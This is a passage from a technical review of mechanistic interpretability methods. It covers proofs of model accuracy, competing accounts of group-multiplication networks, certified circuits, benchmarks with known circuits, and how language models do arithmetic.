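Gross and colleagues also measured how much of each model a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the parameters that remain free if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. The count was about 2³⁰ for brute force and 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, and shorter proofs tended to have lower counts. For proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter in models that fitted the interpretation better. This relationship was moderate, with the quality of the fit explaining about 41% of the variation in the bound for the strategy with the clearest trend.

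The main obstacle to shorter proofs was that small errors accumulated. A hundred unrelated errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to about 0.1. But without an explanation of why they partly cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

This happened with the matrix that determines how much attention each number gets. One component of the matrix was about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component changed little. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes many operations. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy was too low to be useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem would be worse in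 deeper networks.

A less demanding approach is to check an explanation step by step on random inputs and report a confidence interval. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) does this for a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In its explanation, the first layer reads the clauses and the second tries different true and false values for the variables. The paper checks each step both on its own and together with all the steps before it.

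The steps need to be checked together as well as individually, because their errors can compound. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition tested the steps only individually. Palumbo and colleagues also check the steps in combination, but these checks are still tests rather than proofs.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations of the same network. The best example is a dispute over networks trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group, a task that generalises modular addition. In the most-studied case, the elements are the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that has the same effect as applying both in turn, which gives 14,400 input pairs. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention, so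 they are not transformers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement $a$ has a matrix $\rho(a)$, and the product of two matrices represents the combined rearrangement. The network would then score each candidate answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

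With 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones, this score counts the objects that $c$ puts in the same place as the combined rearrangement does. The score is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, because two rearrangements cannot differ in only one place. In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found a more compact 4 × 4 version and a signal for whether a rearrangement is even or odd. With rotation matrices instead, the same formula gives the cosine scores of modular addition.

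The predicted scores from these two parts accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the main network's outputs. Chughtai and colleagues also reported finding the matrices $\rho(a)$, $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(ab)$ inside the network, and ablating them destroyed its performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the part that handles even and odd rearrangements. In their account, each neuron checks for membership of a coset, a certain kind of subset of a group, such as all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5.

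A neuron can check whether the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in place 5 by adding two numbers. The first number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the second rearrangement moves the object in place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to place 5. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 2 and the second moves the object in place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. The sum is zero only when the two places match, so any other sum rules out answers with object 1 in place 5.

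A single neuron detects only positive sums, because its activation function turns negative ones into zero. The network therefore needs neurons with opposite signs, and it combines the outputs of many such neurons to identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues argue that the networks' scores match the trace because the networks count the cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer. For checks like the one in the example, that count is the number of objects in the same place, which the trace of the 5 × 5 matrices also measures. A match with the trace therefore doesn't show whether the networks multiply matrices or count cosets.

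Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, while reversing both signs left it unchanged. Replacing the activation function with the absolute value, so that one neuron could detect both positive and negative sums, made the loss even smaller. These results fit the coset account well but were weaker evidence for it than they seemed.

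### Judging the accounts with proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and found results in the same direction. Successful predictions were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although a failed one would have counted strongly against it.

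They argue that both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not specify how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the activation function multiplies matrices. Many choices of numbers would make the sum zero for the right candidates, but Stander and colleagues did not explain why it should be far from zero for a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues propose that the network learns a set of vectors that the matrices only shuffle. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. A neuron's response to one input then depends only on where that input moves a particular object, as in the coset account, and is also a combination of matrix entries, as in the matrix account.

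This explained why networks learned one 4 × 4 version of the matrices much more often than another, a result that had puzzled earlier researchers. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the first version and ten for the second, so the second needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues constructed an idealised network that follows their account exactly, to turn the account into a proof. In this network, the score of a candidate $c$ depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, so the gap between the correct answer's score and the next highest is the same for every pair of inputs. One run of the idealised network is enough to find this gap.

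The proof then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer wins by a margin of 10 in the idealised scores, its real score is at most 3 lower, and the real scores of wrong answers are at most 4 higher, then the right answer still wins by at least 3. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the idealised margin exceeds the sum of these two bounds.

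Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, all of which were almost perfectly accurate. They compared it with brute force and with a proof based on the coset account:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not match their account. In some, a vector that should have been the same for all 25 neurons varied, and in others some of the pairs were missing. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that matched it.

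The later account therefore covers about half of the networks, even though all 100 fit the earlier descriptions of individual neurons. A researcher who had checked only the neurons could have concluded that all the networks used one mechanism.

The result for cosets does not refute that account. Translating an explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% could mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that a better proof was possible. Brute force can measure these networks' accuracy in about two seconds, so the shorter proof was mainly useful for identifying networks that the researchers did not yet understand.

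### Certifying that a circuit matches its model

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines a circuit as input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance of the full model's at every point in a region around chosen inputs. To check this, the researchers feed the same input to the full model and to a copy in which only the circuit is active. A program called a verifier then looks for any input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. The verifier works with ranges of values and allows for its own approximation errors, so if it rules out such an input, none exists.

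The search for a circuit starts with the full model and removes components one by one, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit passes its test. The paper compares circuits that had to pass the verifier with circuits that only had to match the model on sampled inputs. It uses image networks for four datasets, with 100 circuits of each kind per dataset.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that were robust throughout the region | Average time to find a certified circuit |
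|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (images for guiding aircraft on the ground) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampling method took less than a second on average and usually produced a circuit that failed on some input close to those it had passed. The certified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST compared with 12.6 for the sampling method.

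A related guarantee covers the values assigned to components outside the circuit, which researchers often set to zero or to an average. A patching-robust circuit stays within the tolerance for every combination of values that inputs in a given region can produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were patching-robust, depending on the dataset.

None of these networks was a transformer or performed an algorithmic task, and the definition does not transfer easily to such tasks. Slightly altering a photograph gives another photograph, but slightly altering the vector for the digit 3 does not give another digit. A guarantee for small regions around the vectors of one sum would therefore cover no other sums, though it could cover small disturbances inside the network. Establishing whether a circuit handles long carry chains would require a guarantee over all the relevant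 sums.

Verification also helps in the search for the smallest circuit that works, but removing components one at a time can miss it. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the model reports whether an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Removing any one component gives wrong answers, so the search stops with all three, even though the $x_2$ component is enough on its own. The paper proves that one-at-a-time removal avoids this problem if adding components to a passing circuit can never make it fail, and gives conditions under which this holds.

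### Certifying the search for a circuit

Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search algorithm on a set of example inputs, and a different set can lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find components whose selection does not depend on a few of the examples.

Their method runs the search many times, each time after deleting every example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. A component counts as "in" if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of these runs, and as "out" if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains, and the final circuit leaves the component out. The theorem states that, with a chosen level of confidence, components that are in or out remain so after up to $r$ edits to the set of examples, where

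$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.9$, the fraction is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so $r=5$.

The formula holds because an edited example can't affect a run that deletes it. With $r$ edits, a run deletes all the affected examples with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, so a component's share of the runs can change by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. At a deletion rate of 0.9, five edits can change the share by at most 41 percentage points, so a component that appeared in more than 95% of runs would still appear in more than 54%. With six edits, the lower bound falls to 48%, which no longer guarantees a majority.

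This argument guarantees that the majority result stays the same, but not that its share stays above the 95% threshold. Suppose a search selects a component whenever at least one of 29 particular examples survives the deletions. The component then appears in 95.3% of runs and counts as "in". Removing one of the 29 examples lowers the share to 94.8%, and the method abstains. The theorem as worded would exclude this, so it is safer to read the guarantee as ruling out only a switch between "in" and "out".

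At a deletion rate of 0.9, no threshold can give a radius above 6. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves fewer examples for each search. With 100 examples and a rate of 0.9, a typical run would use about ten. Anani and colleagues used a radius of 1 for most of their image experiments and reached 59 with larger sets of examples. They estimated the shares from 1,000 runs, at 99.9% confidence.

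They tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. On familiar prompts for three language tasks, including the name-completion task, the certified circuits kept 100% accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary circuits. This suggests that many of the unstable components were unnecessary for the tasks.

The image results require more caution. Anani and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each class, such as crocodiles, and tested it only on images of that class. On one set of difficult images, the circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%, so the circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour on those images. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100% on the crocodile test, so a high score does not establish that a circuit can tell crocodiles from anything else.

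The theorem covers only the result of the search, not whether the circuit matches the model or whether the model is correct. A search on 1,000 random sums would include only about three on which the invented adder fails. The circuit it finds might be stable under any five edits to those sums, but replacing them with a stress set would take hundreds of edits, far more than the guarantee covers. Even a circuit that stayed the same on the stress set could be the one that drops the carries.

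### How far the methods scale

Methods with weaker guarantees scale better to large networks. Certifying a circuit search does not require analyzing the network's weights, and Anani and colleagues kept the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single search by reusing calculations. They expect the method to work for larger language models but have not tested it on any.

Verifying a circuit against its model takes much more computation, because the verifier has to bound the whole network's behaviour at every step of the search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

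Proofs of accuracy give the strongest conclusions but have been applied to the smallest models. Besides the 151 models for four numbers, Gross and colleagues checked their approach on 604 others with different values of K, but all were one-layer, attention-only transformers. They leave MLPs and the rescaling steps of ordinary transformers to future work. They also suggest replacing worst-case bounds on unexplained errors with estimates of typical errors. This could keep the errors from overwhelming the result in larger models, but the result would no longer be a proof, and the estimates could miss the rare inputs that stress tests are designed to find.

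## Checking the tests on models whose mechanism is known

A test for a mechanism can reject a model that uses the proposed mechanism or accept one that works differently. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need positive controls, which are models known to use the mechanism, and negative controls, which are models known not to use it.

Suppose a test passes 90% of positive controls and 60% of negative ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a new model uses the mechanism by only 90/60 = 1.5. Someone who tried the test only on positive controls would see the 90% pass rate and overrate the test.

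### Transformers with a built-in program

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so the mechanism of the resulting network is known in advance. One such program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x. For "xaxx", the fractions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. In the compiled network, an MLP marks every x with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks.

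Compiled networks, however, differ from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, so a method could work well on them and fail on an ordinary network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled ones. They assigned each step of the program to a head or MLP in the new network, then made the same interchange intervention in both networks and penalised the new one if its output differed. This kind of training already existed, but a network can satisfy it even when parts other than the assigned one affect the answer. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the part assigned to this outputs 3x + 2, while two other parts output x and −x. Those two cancel out, so every intervention on the assigned part gives the expected result. But replacing the x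 with its value on another input changes the answer.

To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the unassigned parts during training and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of check on all validation inputs. The full collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for the name-completion task.

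Even in these models, the mechanism is not fully known. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero (zero ablation) instead of resampling them, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. In one model, half of those parts changed the output on at least 75% of inputs. They may supply constants, whose role resampling cannot detect. Gupta and colleagues accept that the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate, but they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

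The other limit matters more for robustness. The training keeps the unassigned parts from affecting the output on inputs like those in training, but may not do so on other inputs. A model from this collection could therefore use different parts on a stress set, so a tester shouldn't assume it is a positive control there.

### How circuit-finding methods score

Circuit-finding methods rank the connections between a network's parts by importance. When researchers know the true circuit, they can score the ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

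Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can switch off. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, had not clearly shown which of the two was better. The hand-derived circuits may be part of the reason, since Gupta and colleagues found that some parts of GPT-2 Small outside the accepted name-completion circuit affected the output more than some parts inside it.

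ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every removal at once. A version of that method that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. But gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the models were perfect. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models.

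Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, put scores on a known circuit beside scores on ordinary language models. An ordinary model has no answer key, so they measured faithfulness instead. Let $m$ be a logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

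which equals 1 if the circuit behaves like the full model. Mueller and colleagues computed $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and took the average distance from 1 as the mismatch. The table shows some results for the name-completion task.

| Method | AUROC on a known circuit (higher is better) | Mismatch, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Mismatch, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
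|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Same, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Same, with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Patching each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small but ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single removals may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening, did fairly well on the known circuit, but its circuits for Qwen were only slightly more faithful than random ones.

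The first column comes from one small model. The random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little. The gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is harder to dismiss. It suggests that a method can find faithful circuits in one model and still be bad at finding the right connections in another. A faithful circuit in an ordinary model may therefore include connections the model doesn't need or omit some that it uses.

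A method with a good AUROC can also return many false connections, because most connections lie outside the circuit. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. A method that finds half of those 20 and wrongly includes 10% of the others will return 10 correct connections and 98 wrong ones.

The benchmark also tests methods for locating individual variables. In one task, Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two-digit addition by patching it from one sum into another. Even in the best layer, the model's answer changed as predicted in at most 66% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 46% for Gemma-2 2B. They consider the Gemma result no better than chance. Either the methods missed the carry or these models add without computing one in that form. Running the same search on a transformer with a built-in carry would help decide between these explanations.

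### A negative control that mostly passed

Habibi and colleagues' study of database queries contains a natural negative control. The model with 93.5% accuracy on names never saw a list of columns (the schema) in training, so it cannot have learned to look names up there. They propose three rules about a model's internals for detecting such models.

They tested this model and a second one, trained with schemas, on 100 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair were the same except for one word in the schema, which was the right column name in the clean prompt and some other word in the corrupted one. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the other word, using the difference between their logits. A pair passes if it satisfies all three rules:

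1. Sensitivity: changing the word changes this preference by at least 0.4.
2. Localisation: copying the clean activation at that word into the corrupted run, at a single layer, restores at least 90% of the change.
3. Reuse: the layer that most often achieves this across all pairs also achieves it for this pair.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76% of the pairs and the model trained without them on 59%. Habibi and colleagues conclude that the rules distinguish the two models better than accuracy does, because the models differ by 17 percentage points on the rules and by about 5 points in the accuracy of names.

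The rules rank the models correctly, and with 100 pairs the difference is probably not sampling noise. But a negative control should rarely pass, and this one passed on 59% of pairs. The model that learned to use schemas passed on 76%, only 1.3 times as often. Someone who had tested only the negative control might have taken its 59% as evidence that it usually consults the schema.

Accuracy also separates the models better than the comparison suggests. They got 94.0% and 72.1% of queries fully right. Changing the input separates them further. The model trained with schemas got no query fully right when the schema was missing, so it depended on having one.

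Most of the difference in pass rates comes from pairs in which the substituted word was a synonym. The model trained with schemas passed 27 of these 40 pairs, and the other model passed 14. When the substituted word was unrelated, they passed 49 and 45 of 60 pairs. This makes sense if the sensitivity rule mostly detects whether a word in the prompt makes the model more likely to write that word. A language model can show this effect without having learned to use schemas. The rule, as Habibi and colleagues define it, also counts changes in either direction, so a pair can pass even if the right column name makes the model less likely to write it.

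The other two rules may add little. The prompts differ in only one word, so restoring the activation at that word before later positions have attended to it removes the whole difference between the runs. Patching at the earliest layers should therefore succeed almost automatically, whatever the model does with the word afterwards. In the model trained with schemas, layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passing cases, which fits this explanation.

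Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks with known mechanisms. They found a gap of 10 to 20 points at several other thresholds, but that doesn't show how often to expect a model without the mechanism to pass. Training many models of each kind with different seeds would let researchers choose a threshold that few negative controls reach.

### A network that had not learned its rule

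A public challenge offered a different check, in which its creator knew the rule behind the training data but the people examining the network did not. The network was a one-layer transformer that read two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. It labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly, and about 97% of the pairs outside its training data. Participants had to find the rule behind the labels and explain how the network computed it.

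Two researchers worked out most of the network's mechanism and argued that it did not contain the rule. With attention fixed at its average values, the network still got 92.7% of the pairs right. In this simplified version, each number pushes the activations by its own learned amount along two important directions, and the network answers 1 roughly when the totals along both directions are high enough. The learned amounts looked like a compressed memory of the regions labelled 0 and 1, with no sign of an equation. Such a memory can give correct answers on new pairs because nearby pairs usually have the same label.

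The researchers checked this with causal scrubbing on the full network. They resampled everything outside the two directions, and within each direction they preserved only whether the total was above its threshold. When the total in one direction was too low for an answer of 1, they resampled the other direction freely. The network still labelled 94.1% of pairs correctly.

This is good evidence for their description of the final step, but weaker evidence that the network contains no trace of the original rule. The description leaves some correct answers unexplained, and failing to find an equation doesn't prove that none exists. The person who set the challenge accepted the solution, but wanted to know why the network's errors clustered near curved boundaries between the regions. He also warned that researchers who choose their own problems tend to choose networks that contain neat algorithms.

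### What random networks can do

A method may also find structure that training did not create. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper similarly reports that a probe on a language model with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

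As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the trained one gives a stronger result. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies can give a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, if the trained network's result is stronger than all of theirs. Other controls randomise only one block of the network or use a partly trained version, to help show where and when a structure appeared.

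A random network can do much more if its input and output layers are trained. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention heads and MLPs of two-layer transformers at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings (the vectors for tokens and positions) and the output layer. The table gives the median accuracy of ten runs, where width is the length of the token vectors.

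| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling a stored item | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Bracket matching didn't require training the position vectors. The task has only four tokens (two brackets and two answers), so about 8,000 trained numbers were enough. According to Zhong and Andreas, this works because the embeddings steer the computation into a small subspace where the random layers happen to do what the task requires. A wider network contains more such subspaces, which fits the failures at width 16.

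The frozen networks also had patterns that researchers often treat as signs of a learned mechanism. In the recall task, one head attended from each value to its label, and a later head used this to find the requested value. In modular addition, the token vectors formed circles. Zhong and Andreas describe the solution as Clock-like, but only one of their two measures supports this. Distance irrelevance was 0.88, close to the earlier Clock network's 0.85, but gradient symmetricity was 0.88, closer to the Pizza network's 0.99 than to the Clock network's 0.33.

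The frozen networks do solve the tasks, so these patterns are not false positives. But the results show that a tidy attention pattern is weak evidence that training shaped the head. To support that claim, a researcher should compare the trained network with a frozen one of the same width. The 100% scores come from ordinary test sets, so they are little evidence that the frozen adders handle long carry chains.

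### Several explanations for one network

Even with perfect controls, two different explanations might pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in multilayer perceptrons small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. They also searched the network for places that matched candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches.

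Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available data cannot determine it, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. For example, an invented network could detect whether two binary inputs differ by computing the answer twice. One half computes "at least one input is 1" minus "both are 1", and the other computes "only the first is 1" plus "only the second is 1". Each half gives 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise. The network adds the halves and answers 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. Deleting either half leaves every answer correct, so each half passes as a complete circuit, though the two use different algorithms.

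An interchange intervention can reveal the problem. On the inputs 0 and 1, the total is 2. If the first half is the whole mechanism, replacing the value of "at least one input is 1" with its value on the inputs 0 and 0 should change the answer to 0. But the total falls only to 1, so the network still answers 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes partly from the same laboratory, recommends such interventions for telling explanations apart, but warns that incompatible explanations can pass them too. It also says that many incompatible circuits can remain even if researchers keep only the smallest faithful circuits, which are sometimes mirror images of each other. It advises researchers to report all the explanations that fit.

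Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique or only needs to let people predict and control the network. For robustness, whether uniqueness matters depends on whether every input can be tested. XOR has only four inputs, so explanations that agree on all of them make the same predictions about the intact network. For addition, two explanations could agree on every sum a researcher tried but give different predictions for sums with long carries.

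Later papers differ on how much the multiplicity matters in larger models, but their results are compatible because their circuits came from different kinds of variation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs for the same task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions, which suggests that the lists of parts vary more than the computation does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but it varied defensible choices of analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

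*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the number of explanations that pass the test can depend on the intervention as well as the model.

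## Evidence from pretrained language models

A pretrained language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Outside researchers usually cannot search its training data, so they cannot tell whether a given sum is new to the model or whether a stress set lies outside the training distribution. They can check indirectly, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) compared the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models at multiplication with frequency statistics from a large collection of web text. The rank correlation between accuracy and frequency fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which Sato interprets as a shift from memorised answers to rules. But the largest model gets 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, and with so few errors the correlation would probably be low even if frequency explained many of them.

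A pretrained language model may also use several methods at once, so ablating one may not change the answer. If the model writes out its working or calls a calculator, a correct answer reveals little about what its layers can compute in one pass. In most studies of mechanisms, the model therefore has to answer immediately.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. The models read each of these numbers as a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to keep the right answer's score close to normal.

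Nikankin and colleagues then listed the problems to which each neuron responded most strongly. They compared this list with the problems that fit simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies between 150 and 180", and assigned the neuron to a rule if the two overlapped by more than 60%. They were able to assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They call each rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics".

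A few crude heuristics can together pick out an exact answer. Suppose one group of neurons raises the logits of all answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165. Only the logit of 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, is raised by all three. Networks trained on modular addition also narrow down the answer with overlapping sets, but their sets all follow one pattern. The heuristics in Llama3-8B are of mixed kinds, and some apply only to part of the range they seem to cover. If enough of them overlap, the model can solve most problems even though no single heuristic works for all of them.

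Two ablation experiments support this account. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one heuristic. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. The drop was limited partly because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer.

In the second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem. Removing neurons whose heuristics applied to the problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose heuristics did not. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer with applicable heuristics reduced accuracy almost to zero, both at the end of training and at every earlier stage they tested.

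Nikankin and colleagues expected the problems that Llama3-8B gets wrong to have fewer neurons whose heuristics apply, but in a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more. The neurons' combined boost to the right answer was only slightly lower on those problems. So the heuristics explain much of how the model gets answers right, but a tester can't yet use them to predict which problems it will get wrong.

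The researchers also wrote the list of rules themselves, and a different list might have produced different results. They warn that models reading one digit per token may work differently.

### Numbers on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

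In their account, the activation for a number $a$ is a linear combination of $a$ itself and its positions on four circles:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

For example, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix.

A test of the helix in GPT-J changed the first number in a sum, then patched in a replacement for the original number's activation. Patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. An activation reconstructed from the helix raised it by 7.21, one reconstructed from the same number of principal components by 6.13, and one from a polynomial with as many terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the formula is not so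 flexible that it fits any data.

Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J, bring the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum $a+b$, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this with the Clock algorithm from modular addition. Their patching is good evidence that the model builds the helix for $a+b$, but weaker evidence of how. In GPT-J the MLPs do most of the combining, as in the Pizza algorithm, whereas the original Clock used attention to multiply the coordinates.

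The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 can implement "the result ends in 8", and one that reads the linear part can implement "the result lies between 150 and 180". The helix could therefore supply the information that the heuristics use. Nikankin and colleagues similarly call such periodic features a partial view of the mechanism. The helix fitted less well outside addition and subtraction, doing worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

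The accounts disagree about whether a single general procedure connects the inputs to the answer. If the model always builds the same helix for a given sum, the later layers should receive similar input for 30 + 40 and 25 + 45, and the model should be about equally reliable on both. If it relies on heuristics tied to particular inputs, its reliability could differ greatly between them. Comparing error rates across pairs with the same sum would help decide between the accounts. Both groups mostly patched problems that the models got right, where the accounts make similar predictions, even though GPT-J gets a fifth of such sums wrong.

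Neither account requires a separate carry variable. For 28 + 45, the model could get the last digit, 3, from one circle and the approximate size from the linear part. This may be why Mueller and colleagues had so much trouble finding a carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B.

### Whether the circuit stays the same

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) compared which attention heads Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, uses for different kinds of addition. They divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, and patched the heads for each type to see which ones mattered.

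The important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17 when both numbers had the same length, concentrated in early and late layers when one number had a single digit, and spread through the network for all other sums. Sun and colleagues left the MLPs out of the comparison because they assumed that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. But in the studies of shorter sums, the MLPs produced the answer, so the comparison may have missed the most important parts of the network.

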